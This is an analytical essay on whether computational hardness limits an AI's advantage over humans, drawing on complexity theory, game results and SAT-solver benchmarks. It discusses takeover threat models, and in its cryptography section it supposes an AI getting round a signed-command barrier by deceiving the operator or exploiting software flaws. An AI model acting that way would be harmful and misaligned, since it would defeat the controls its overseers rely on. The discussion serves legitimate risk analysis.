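# Whether shared computational limits cancel an AI's advantage over humans

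## The argument from shared limits and the reply to it

In the shared-limits argument, some sceptics of AI risk claim that a machine more intelligent than people would gain little power over them, because planning, prediction and strategy are hard in a mathematical sense for every thinker. The standard answer, the relative-advantage reply, is that people face the same limits, so a machine only has to do better than its rivals. Both sides use terms from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems.

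### Hard problems

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from its instances. The travelling salesman problem is to find, for any set of cities and the distances between them, the shortest tour that visits every city once and ends where it began. A courier's round of forty particular towns is one instance. Theorists judge how hard the problem is by how the running time of a method for solving it grows as the instances get bigger, and the exact number of seconds hardly matters.

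The obvious way to solve the travelling salesman problem is to measure every possible tour and keep the shortest. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, which a laptop can check almost instantly, but twenty allow about 60 million billion. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) separates running times that grow reasonably with the size n of the problem, like n or n², from those that grow unreasonably, like 2ⁿ. Theorists call growth polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, and they call growth like 2ⁿ exponential. Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. Cleverer methods for the travelling salesman problem exist, but their running times still grow exponentially. The Held-Karp method, which reuses the answers to smaller pieces of the tour, takes roughly 2ⁿ time,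 as Aaronson notes elsewhere, so each added city about doubles the work.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since anyone given such a tour can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Finding such a tour is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves all its instances quickly, and nearly all complexity theorists assume that none exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it.

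The word "all" matters in that sentence because a method counts as fast only if it is fast on every instance of a given size, including the hardest. Most hardness theorems are about this worst case and about exact answers. They do not imply that the courier's forty towns are a hard instance, or that it is hard to find a tour one per cent longer than the shortest.

### Naam's argument and Gwern's list

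Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University, set out the argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. He disputed Vernor Vinge's picture of an intelligence explosion, in which the first smarter-than-human machine designs a smarter one in less time than its own design took, and so on until each step takes microseconds. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam thinks this is almost certainly wrong because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modeling a molecule exactly requires solving Schrödinger's equation, which is infeasible beyond a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations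 take time that grows with the square of the system's size.

He then carries the square over to the design of minds. Suppose that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, and that the difficulty of designing intelligence rises as the square of the intelligence wanted. Twice the designing power then buys a factor of √2, so the AI's successor is about 40 per cent more intelligent than the AI. That successor leads its own maker by only √2, and the square root of √2 gives the next version a gain of 19 per cent. The gains multiply as 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) and so on, and the product approaches 2. At best the AI doubles its own intelligence. (The original post had the AI designing a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That seems to be the same √2, divided by the AI's own 2.)

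On these numbers the AI still goes from twice the team's intelligence to four times. The ceiling also rests on the odd assumption that each mind's next gain depends on its lead over its immediate maker. Consider an alternative model where past work keeps its value, reaching ability *I* takes *I*² units of work in total, and a mind of ability *I* does *I* units a year. Ability then rises from 1 to 1.41 after one year, 1.85 after two and 2.29 after three, and continues at close to half a unit a year, with no explosion and no ceiling. So quadratic difficulty may well rule out the runaway that Naam was attacking, but it doesn't rule out a large and growing lead.

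Naam also makes an argument that depends little on complexity. Corporations, he writes, are already minds of far more than human intelligence that work on their own improvement. Intel pools tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software that helps design the next ones. This loop has helped keep computing power doubling at a roughly constant pace, without causing runaway improvement. He thinks the first smarter-than-human AI would not come close to equalling the tens or hundreds of thousands of minds whose work went into building it.

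William Hertling (2014) replied respectfully to Naam soon afterwards in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He likened the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough to settle the matter. Others have since made arguments similar to Naam's, including Keith Adams, who draws on complexity theorems, and the blogger titotal, who points to the difficulty of calculating a material's band gap.

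Naam was writing about how fast an AI could improve itself. The shared-limits argument is wider, since it is meant to cover anything an AI might try to do. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, who rejects the argument, wrote out the steps it would need:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard classes such as NP-hard. (His examples include route planning, theorem proving, training neural networks and playing Go.)
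2. Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. The reward for solving a slightly larger one is only slightly greater.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

An AI that became the best agent in the world would then change little. Gwern adds the assumption that if each AI has small effects, all of them together do too. These premises imply that AI as a whole will have small long-term consequences.

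The argument has force because, if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to every method anyone will ever devise, including those only a superior mind could think of. Greater speed also helps very little. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities, a computer a thousand times faster can handle ten more cities in the same time, and one a million times faster can handle twenty more. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a human could therefore plan a tour of sixty cities where the human manages forty, which is not obviously a decisive advantage.

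But that gain is small because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If it grows as n², as it does for Naam's fast chemical approximations, the same thousandfold speed-up increases the solvable size by a factor of about 32. A hard problem therefore need not limit a faster machine to slightly larger cases, although Naam treats quadratic and exponential growth as differing only in degree. Much depends on which kind of growth describes the tasks that bring power.

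Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the five premises but thinks all of them are questionable or false. He objects that hardness proofs generally apply to general-purpose methods that solve the worst instances exactly, while a working planner can accept a near-best answer to an ordinary case. Complexity theory also deliberately leaves out constant factors, the differences in hardware and programming that can make one agent thousands of times faster than another even when their running times grow at the same rate with problem size. Naam's model assumes a fixed amount of computation, but an agent can acquire more. Small advantages sometimes bring large rewards, and those rewards can compound. Software can also be copied, so millions of AIs might matter collectively even if each is only human-level.

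Gwern goes on to claim that any one of these objections destroys the argument. He is right that an argument fails if one of its steps does, but that failure gives no reason to believe the opposite conclusion. His closing remark that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what agents can do is rather too strong. Aaronson, who knows well how the theory can mislead, reports that in practice polynomial problems are mostly manageable and exponential ones mostly are not. Learning that a task is NP-hard is therefore some evidence that nobody will do it perfectly at scale. The relative-advantage reply is an objection to the further claim that this limit protects anyone from a better-equipped rival.

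### The reply

Scott Aaronson gives the reply in *P ?= NP* (2017), a long survey of that unsolved question, among caveats about its relevance to AI. He writes that P ≠ NP would limit every ordinary digital computer and plausibly the human brain as well, so it doesn't show how the two compare. It also wouldn't rule out robots taking over the world, because they wouldn't have to solve every NP problem. It would be enough for them to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often finds a good answer but guarantees nothing. Aaronson's *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* similarly describes human mathematics as a hit-or-miss activity that relies on evolved tricks.

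The forum version of the reply uses chess as its example. Even grandmasters make mistakes constantly, as Gwern points out. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player on record, makes them too, but he still beats an amateur nearly every time because his mistakes are fewer and smaller. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* extends the example to the chess program Stockfish, which has an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength used to calculate the expected score between two players) of about 3700, over 800 points above Carlsen's record of 2882. People still understand some positions better than Stockfish does, but it wins anyway. The post suggests that an AI might likewise win a fight for control of the future without surpassing people in every field.

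Go is a clearer example because it is formally a hard problem. Gwern describes deciding who wins from a given position as belonging to a complexity class possibly harder than NP. He raises this in reply to Nathan Myhrvold, who wrote that people who work on computationally hard problems need never lack for work and mentioned chess and Go programs in the same passage. Go is as hard a problem as it ever was, and no program has found perfect play, but machines beat the best human players.

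The reply seems to me-proof in one respect only: it shows that a limit on both sides cannot settle which side is ahead.

That refutes the shared-limits argument as Gwern presents it, but it is not evidence that AI will be ahead. In his sentence, Aaronson describes what robots would need without giving any reason to think they have it or will get it.

### Three questions in one

The chess example persuades quickly because it settles three separate questions at once: whether the stronger side has an edge, whether that edge decides the contest, and who the opponent is. An edge here is the amount by which one side's chance of success per decision, game or round exceeds its rival's. In chess the edge is large and well measured, a game has dozens of moves in which it can affect the result, and the opponent is one person with the same pieces. Other contests may not meet these conditions.

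Whether an AI has an edge over humans at a task depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible. Two competent players of noughts and crosses draw every game, so greater intelligence wouldn't help either of them. Hard problems can lack headroom too. Gwern cites a travelling salesman instance with 1,904,711 cities for which researchers had, by 2007, found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. He uses it to show that NP-hardness doesn't stop people from getting good answers. This counts against the shared-limits argument, but it also means that even a perfect intelligence could shorten that tour by less than 0.05 per cent.

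At the other extreme, a task may leave plenty of room for improvement that neither humans nor an AI can achieve. Aaronson offers cryptography as a counterexample to the common claim that good-enough answers are nearly always available in practice, since the whole field aims to make that claim false. A somewhat better heuristic doesn't help anyone break a sound cipher. He also suspects that our methods look better in everyday experience than they are, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. Gwern replies that attackers seldom need to break the cipher. Intelligence agencies steal keys, intercept computers in the post and plant faults in software. That may well be right, but it changes the question from who computes better to who can find a way around the cipher.

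A real advantage may still not matter much, but Gwern lists cases where a small one does: a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second, an investor who does one per cent better each year ends up with a fortune, and a haulier who cuts the last one or two per cent of waste substantially increases a thin profit margin. These advantages matter for different reasons. The winner of the race takes the whole prize, the investor's gains compound, and the haulier's costs are large relative to its profits. Where none of these mechanisms operates, a slightly better decision may earn only slightly more, as the sceptics suppose. Chance also matters, because the weaker side can win a single contest even if it would lose over a thousand.

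An AI's advantage also depends on the opponent it is measured against. Aaronson's robots have to be smarter than "us", which could mean a typical person, the best specialist, or humanity with its firms, armies, libraries and computers. Naam's remarks about Intel bear on this, since a machine could beat every individual engineer and still fall short of the company. The opponent may also be using AI, in which case the machine's lead over an unaided person is the wrong measure. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in Aaronson's remark and still hold that the AI's edge over a particular opponent in a particular contest is too small to fear.

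### Which evidence tests which step

Gwern's steps need different kinds of evidence, and most kinds bear on only one or two steps. In the table, "reformulation" means describing a problem differently so that a short solution can be found.

| Kind of evidence | Step it tests | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Most tasks are hard, and hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes | Whether hardness limits the edge between two rivals |
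| Computing practice | The same claims, on ordinary instances instead of the worst | Whether an edge exists |
| Proofs and laboratory studies of reformulation | The best agent solves only slightly larger tasks | Whether an edge exists |
| Probability models | Slightly better performance brings only slightly greater reward | Whether an edge decides a contest |
| Game records | The same claim, with measured gaps in skill | Whether an edge exists, and whether it decides |
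| Field data on markets, evolution and conquest | Slightly greater rewards have small long-run effects | Whether an edge decides outside games |
| Studies of information | None of the five | Whether more computation would help at all |
| Case reports of changed games | The agent must solve the hard task as given | Whether a rival can go round the problem |
| Trials of AI against people | The best agent is only slightly better | How large the edge is, and over whom |

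Gwern's list covers only computation, so studies of information are a separate matter. A courier with a perfect route planner still loses an hour if the planner has no data on a bridge closure, and a faster processor won't supply that data. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak and Edelman, makes the difficulty of prediction one of its main points. A sceptic who follows it can give up every claim about NP-hardness and still doubt that extra intelligence improves foresight much.

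## What complexity theorems say about two limited rivals

The first two steps on Gwern's list, that most tasks are hard and that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, rest on theorems. Some of these theorems are about strategic problems: board games, planning with incomplete information, and working out what a rival will do. The theorems are exact about the problems they cover, but people often cite them for slightly different problems.

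### Games on boards of any size

Ordinary chess can't be hard in the theorists' sense because it is a finite game, as UC Irvine's *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* notes, and its board has a fixed size. Theorists instead study chess on an n × n board. *Playing games with algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2009) describes the version that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein analysed in 1981. Each side has one king, the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board, and the proof needs no knights. The problem is to decide who can force checkmate from a given position.

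Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is complete for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. This means that it is in EXP and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. According to Aaronson, Hartmanis and Stearns showed in 1965 that some problems in EXP cannot be solved in polynomial time. Generalised chess therefore cannot be solved in polynomial time either, whether or not P = NP.

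The unconditional proof applies to chess without the fifty-move rule, which lets a tournament player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Storer showed that with a comparable limit on the n × n board, chess is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists firmly expect that PSPACE contains problems with no polynomial-time method, but they haven't proved it, so there is no unconditional proof that this version of chess lacks one.

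A ban on repeating any earlier position makes the problem harder, because players must track the whole history of the game. Robson proved that chess and checkers with such a ban are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. He also proved that Go is EXP-complete under Japanese rules, which allow some cycles of moves to continue indefinitely. Chinese rules forbid repetition, and nobody made progress on that version for more than forty years. Bläser and Czerner (2026) showed in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that it is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a compact description of the positions that have already occurred. Without that description, the question is still open.

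All these proofs work by building special positions that encode some other hard problem, and these positions may look nothing like a real game. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's admission that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from any reasonable start, though Bläser and Czerner's own Go positions are reachable by legal play. The theorem rules out a fast method that is right about every position on every board, but it doesn't show how often a good player goes wrong in the positions that come up in real games.

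### Planning, and predicting a rival

Most real strategy, unlike board games, involves hidden information. The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, in which a situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the planner's choices, and each step brings some reward. The planner wants a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares two versions of the problem. If the planner always sees the current state, polynomial-time methods exist, including dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. If the planner sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so even less likely to have a fast method than the NP-complete problems.

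A shopkeeper who counts the stock every night has the first problem, and one who has to guess it from the till receipts has the second. The second shopkeeper's best action can depend on everything observed so far. With two possible observations a day, there are about a billion possible histories after thirty days.

The 1987 result puts no limit on the size of the policy, which could be too large for anyone to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* deals with the more realistic case of a policy that has to be small. Finding the best small policy is still hard, though the problem falls in a class that is probably somewhat easier than PSPACE. Even calculating how well a given small policy will perform is hard.

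This is probably the theorem closest to what sceptics mean when they call strategy intractable. But it also implies that two rivals in the same contest can face problems of very different difficulty if one of them sees more of the state. This advantage is limited because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and a war or an economy has astronomically many.

Predicting an opponent raises another problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium. In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved, with improvements by Chen and Deng, that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason that equilibria do. The problem can't be NP-complete, because the answer to "Is there an equilibrium?" is always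 yes. Aaronson informally describes the PPAD result as coming as close to NP-completeness as such a problem could.

Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are an awkward exception for sceptics, because methods for finding an equilibrium in polynomial time have existed for decades. This doesn't contradict the chess theorem, even though chess is zero-sum, because the two results measure size differently. The fast methods take as input a table with a row for every complete strategy of one player and a column for every complete strategy of the other. For chess, that table would be far too large to write out.

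Aaronson describes a theorem, proved by Neyman in 1985, that differs from those so far in having two limited players. The players meet for a known number of rounds, N. In each round they earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. Perfectly rational players defect in the last round, because no retaliation can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman showed that if both players are simple machines with at least two internal states but fewer than N, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, because neither machine has enough memory to count to the last round.

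Now suppose that only one player can count the rounds of a 100-round game, and that the other cooperates first and then copies the counter's previous move. The counter does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which gives it 301 points to the other's 297. Its computational advantage is worth almost nothing here, as the shared-limits argument implies. But if the last round counted a thousand times as much as the others, the same extra memory would be worth a great deal. How much the advantage matters depends on the payoffs, which complexity theory doesn't supply.

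### What a thousand times more computing buys

The third step on Gwern's list is that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. This holds for methods that take 2ⁿ steps, as in the travelling salesman example, where a thousand times more computing adds only log₂ 1,000, or about ten, to the solvable size. If the method takes n³ steps, the same increase in computing multiplies the solvable size by ten, the cube root of 1,000.

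The table shows the largest problem size a better-equipped agent could handle using the same method as a rival whose limit is size 40.

| Steps needed | Rival | 1,000 times the computing | 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 2 to the power √n | 40 | 265 | 689 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 40 | 112 | 185 |
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Theorists can call the last three rows exponential. Aaronson notes that most work in the field uses the word for growth like 2 to the power √n as well as 2ⁿ. Proving that a problem is EXP-complete doesn't by itself show which of these rows it belongs in. The sceptics' premise is therefore sound for the bottom row, doubtful for the two above it and wrong for the top one.

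Even in the bottom row, the sum gives the problem sizes each agent can solve, not who would win a contest between them. Suppose a human team can find the exact best tour of up to forty cities and an AI can do it for up to fifty. With thirty cities, they tie. With forty-five, the AI has the exact answer and the team has only a good guess. With ninety, neither has the exact answer, and the better guesser wins. The theorems imply that both agents have limits, but not how far apart those limits are. The gap matters only if the contest includes problems between the two limits or if one side guesses better than the other.

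The size of the gain is a poor guide to its effect on a contest, as chess shows. A typical position offers around thirty legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs about thirty times as much computing to see one move further, and a thousandfold advantage lets it see only about two moves further. That is a tiny gain in problem size, but a player who sees a trap two moves before the opponent does can use it to win the game.

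Aaronson's example of a problem that is intractable for both people and ordinary computers is factoring, which means splitting a large number into its prime factors. He writes that computers still have "a definite advantage" at it, so one rival can clearly outperform the other even on a problem that is intractable for both.

He also takes up the complaint that theorems about what happens as n grows without limit strictly imply nothing about an n of 10,000. He agrees that this is logically true, but he thinks people who reject the conclusions of the best available theory owe some explanation of why it fails in their case, which seems fair. A strategist who claims to find perfect plans for huge problems deserves suspicion, but these theorems don't bear on whether one strategist can find better plans than another.

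### How hardness can keep a skill gap open

Easy games often put players on an equal footing, an effect the shared-limits argument attributes to hardness. Noughts and crosses is the familiar example, but nim is more instructive because it doesn't look easy. Nim players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is far from obvious, but a simple rule finds it. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, as 011, 100 and 101, and checks whether each column contains an even number of ones. The middle column has only one, so the player to move can win by making all the columns even, which means reducing the heap of 3 to 1. After that, the player can use the same rule to answer every reply.

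Fraenkel points out that a moderately sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess. Yet once both players know the rule for winning, the starting heaps decide the winner, and even a vastly more intelligent player has no advantage. A large number of possibilities therefore isn't enough to make a game hard or to make skill matter.

Checkers is a similar case, though reaching the result took more work. Schaeffer and colleagues computed in 2007 that perfect play from the standard opening position leads to a draw, as Demaine and Hearn report. Two programs that follow that solution will draw every game, and improving one of them won't change the result. A person without the solution can still lose, so the solution closes the gap only if both sides have it.

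Hex shows the difference between proving that a winning strategy exists and finding one. Two players fill hexagons on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. He argued that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't identify the winning moves, and nobody has an efficient general method for finding them. On a large board, a stronger player who moves second can therefore still beat a weaker player who moves first.

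The theorems about chess and Go guarantee that, on large enough boards, every fast player will mishandle some positions. A rival may be able to exploit those mistakes, so the hardness of these games leaves room for a skill gap.

But the possibility of playing better than the best player matters only if someone can learn to do it. Chess has learnable structure. A queen is usually worth more than a rook, an exposed king is usually a liability, and a player who understands a little more of this plays a little better. Game designers call a game deep if it keeps rewarding study in this way. Some other hard tasks have no such structure to learn. If two agents race to guess a random key of 128 binary digits, and one makes a trillion guesses a second while the other makes a million times more, the faster agent is a million times likelier to succeed. But its chance of finding the key within a year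 is still only about one in ten trillion.

A relative advantage therefore matters most in tasks that are too hard for anyone to solve completely but regular enough for partial understanding to help. Complexity classes don't identify those tasks. Generalised chess is EXP-complete, for example, but that doesn't establish whether ordinary positions contain patterns a player can learn. Whether war, commerce or persuasion is more like chess or like guessing a cryptographic key is an empirical question that worst-case theorems can't settle.

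### Cryptography and Adams's barriers

Cryptography is the best case for the sceptics because the defender chooses the instance. A courier can't choose where the customers live, and a chess position results from both players' moves. Someone who encrypts a message picks a key at random from a range that cryptographers have selected so that nearly every key is hard to break. This requires more than worst-case hardness, since a cipher that is secure for only a few keys would be useless. Aaronson reports that almost all complexity theorists believe NP contains problems that are hard on average, though nobody has proved it. For a few problems, including the discrete logarithm problem that some ciphers rely on, theorists know that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones.

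The scaling calculation now favors the weaker side. If an attacker has to try every key, each extra binary digit doubles the work. An attacker with a million times more computing power can search keys twenty digits longer, but the defender can cancel that gain by adding twenty digits to the key, which takes very little extra computation. The attacker's work grows exponentially with key length and the defender's only polynomially, so the relative-advantage reply fails here.

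Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes that people who want obstacles around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. Adams, who was involved in starting the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, thinks that fears of superintelligence depend on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or compute its limits. Hardness does have a definition, and it applies to every possible method, however clever its inventor. Even if nobody builds such obstacles, he expects AIs to be constrained because hard problems are so common in ordinary settings. He admits that he has no worked-out way of turning cryptography into AI safety. More modestly, he wants anyone who calls for extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry, to have to argue from something as rigorous as complexity theory.

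His complaint about definitions has some force against people who reason from the word "superintelligence" alone. It has less force against the relative-advantage reply, which doesn't need a definition of intelligence. Chess programs beat grandmasters even though people haven't agreed on what intelligence is, and an AI could outcompete people at acquiring money or influence without such agreement too.

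The proposal to build deliberate barriers is much stronger than the prediction that AIs will be constrained without them. Adams illustrates hardness with the travelling salesman problem and two other NP-complete problems, but NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances that arise naturally are easy. Conversely, factoring supports much of the encryption on the internet, although there is strong evidence that it isn't NP-complete. Problems that nobody designed as barriers may stop an AI at some size, but they also stop people, perhaps at smaller sizes.

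Whether a deliberate barrier holds also depends on the kind of machine the attacker has. Adams says that hardness results hold for any machine that obeys the principles of computers "we currently know how to design". Factoring has no known fast method on ordinary computers, but it has one on quantum computers, which nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. Deliberate barriers could still work, but their designers would need to choose the hard problem carefully.

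The more serious difficulty is that a cipher protects only the parts of a system that its designers apply it to. Suppose that engineers build a power station whose controls obey only commands signed with an operator's secret key. If an AI can't forge the signature, greater intelligence is unlikely to change that. But it might still deceive the operator into signing a command, or find a fault in the software that checks signatures, much as the intelligence agencies in Gwern's examples bypass a cipher instead of breaking it. The sceptic could rightly answer that a sound cipher still helps, because it closes one route and forces the attacker to look for another. On the remaining routes, however, the attacker is again looking for mistakes that the defenders are trying not to make, and no theorem guarantees that the defenders will win.

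## How hard problem classes behave in practice

People have found exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem for up to 85,900 cities, so the second step on Gwern's list, that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, does not hold for that problem in practice. The 85,900 cities are points on a computer chip, and in 2006 William Cook and colleagues proved that their tour of them was the shortest possible. The number of possible tours has about 386,500 digits. Even the Held-Karp method, which takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities, would need a number of steps more than 25,000 digits long.

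Cook's group avoided both searches by working on a lower bound. They first allowed a tour to use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another, as long as the fractions at each city added up to two. Computers solve this easier problem quickly, and its answer is never longer than the best real tour, since every real tour obeys the same rule. The group then raised the lower bound by adding conditions that all real tours meet but the fractional answer broke, for example that at least two roads must leave any cluster of cities. When they ran out of useful conditions, they split the problem into one branch in which the tour uses a certain road and another in which it doesn't. Once they had ruled out a shorter tour in every branch, they had proved that the tour they already had was optimal. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, shared among many machines.

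None of this contradicts NP-hardness, because the same method can take exponential time on other instances, some of them far smaller. Near-best answers take much less computation to find, and they too are better in practice than theory guarantees. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, a well-known fast method always finds a tour at most about 50 per cent longer than the shortest. The tour of 1.9 million cities in Gwern's essay was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest, but nobody could have guaranteed that before computing it.

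### Random formulas and industrial ones

Researchers have studied the gap between theory and practice most thoroughly on satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A formula is usually written as a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of a few conditions holds, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that people turn circuit checking, software verification and the choice of compatible software packages into SAT, so the hardness of these formulas has practical consequences.

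A random formula can be built with n variables and m clauses of three variables each. Every clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any given setting of all the variables satisfies the formula with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ settings, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. That number drops below one above about 5.19 clauses per variable, so almost every large formula beyond that ratio has no solution. In experiments, large formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Between the two ratios, the expected number stays above one because a few formulas have huge numbers of solutions.

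Random 3-SAT instances are hardest at around 4.27 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, there are plenty of solutions and a solver soon finds one. With far more, a solver runs into contradictions early, although the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Near 4.27, a solver can assign many variables before it reaches a contradiction, and several hundred variables may be too many for a program that has to prove that no solution exists. Yet modern solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables and clauses, as Green and colleagues note. The ratio of clauses to variables does little to predict how hard these formulas are, because their clauses aren't random. They may describe a circuit in which each gate connects to a few others, or a timetable that repeats the same rule for every day of the week.

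Solvers exploit such regularities mainly by learning from contradictions. Take a package manager choosing which programs to install. Program A needs B. Programs B and C together need D but also clash with it. The solver picks A, which forces B, then thirty unrelated programs, and finally C, which means D is both required and forbidden. An older solver undoes its latest choice and may hit the same clash again with many other combinations of the thirty unrelated programs. A modern solver traces the contradiction to B and C, adds the clause "not both B and C", and jumps back past the unrelated choices. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) dates it to around 2000 and lists later refinements, including rules for which variable to try next, when to restart the search and which learned clauses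 to delete.

The annual SAT Competition measures how well solvers do in practice. In 2025 it gave them 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas, and a solver that answered "no solution" had to supply a proof that a separate program could check. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 formulas and the next two solved 321 and 317. The winner's success rate of 82 per cent probably understates how solvers do on everyday work, because the organisers look for challenging formulas and listed the answers to 62 of the 400 as unknown.

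The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much extra computing helps. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by one of the competing groups, says that the best solver on a single processor core solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The winner on 32 cores solved 300 within 1,000 seconds, and the group's own entry on 800 cores solved 301 within 200 seconds. If the three tracks shared the same formulas, as the group's comparison implies, the 800-core entry had 32 times the processor time of the single-core solver and solved 25 more formulas, an increase of nine per cent. The figure is only a rough guide because the programs and deadlines differed, but it fits the sceptics' third step well. However, the largest machine solved at least as many formulas as the others in a fraction of the time, and in a race that could matter more than the 25 extra formulas.

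### Better programs instead of bigger machines

Improvements in the program itself have been more uneven. Yu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, gave AI agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition and let them rewrite it over 70 rounds, with only the 2024 formulas as feedback. In the researchers' own tests, the best resulting solver solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, against 334 and 331 for that year's top two entrants on the same machines. Those two did slightly worse in the official competition, which used different hardware. The AI-written solver therefore had a modest lead over the best human-led work in the field.

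Green and colleagues got much larger gains by giving up generality. They took 189 families of formulas, each from a common origin, and had an AI coding agent write a separate solver for each family. The agent saw 80 per cent of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. They compared it with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the formulas the agent saw. The specialised solvers scored better on 121 of the 189 families. On a score that combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas, they were on average about five times better when the time for checking answers was included, and twelve times better when it wasn't. Each solver cost about $37 and took an hour and a half to build.

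The agents invented no new algorithms. They mostly recognised what problem a formula encoded and picked a published method that suited it. One solver detects when a formula requires more rooks than a chessboard has rows, with only one rook allowed per row, and then uses a simple count instead of a search. For some kinds of constraint, the choice of method determines whether solving takes exponential or polynomial time. Clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for constraints on whether a sum is odd or even, while elimination, as in school algebra, handles them in polynomial time.

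These gains depend on the regularity being present. In one family, the specialist was 10,000 times worse than the general solver because of a single test formula whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered. The agent had seen nothing like it in training. Without that formula, the specialist was twice as good as the general solver, checking included. Gains also shrank outside the benchmark. When the researchers put specialists into five real systems and tried them on new targets, the specialists beat the existing tools in only two. Some of the other systems already used custom methods or ran their solvers in a mode the specialists didn't support.

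Green and colleagues also write that a general solver assembled from over a hundred specialized prototypes won the SAT track at the 2026 competition. It may not have beaten the main-track winner, because SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* puts AI-generated solvers in separate sub-tracks that aren't eligible for the regular prizes.

### Why ordinary instances are easy

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, goes further than Gwern and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human capabilities. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable are a counterexample, since they are hard in practice for much the reason theory suggests. But the post is right that a particular instance may have some regularity to exploit, and theorists have tried to identify which regularities make an instance easy.

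A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given the right values, lets a simple, fast method settle everything else. If a formula has 7,000 variables but a known backdoor of 12, a solver needs to try at most 2¹², or 4,096, settings and can finish each one quickly. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman, who introduced the idea in 2003, reported a logistics-planning formula with almost exactly those numbers. Backdoors explain well how a huge formula can be easy to solve, but they are less useful for predicting which formulas will be, because finding a smallest backdoor is itself hard and researchers have often found backdoors by watching a solver succeed.

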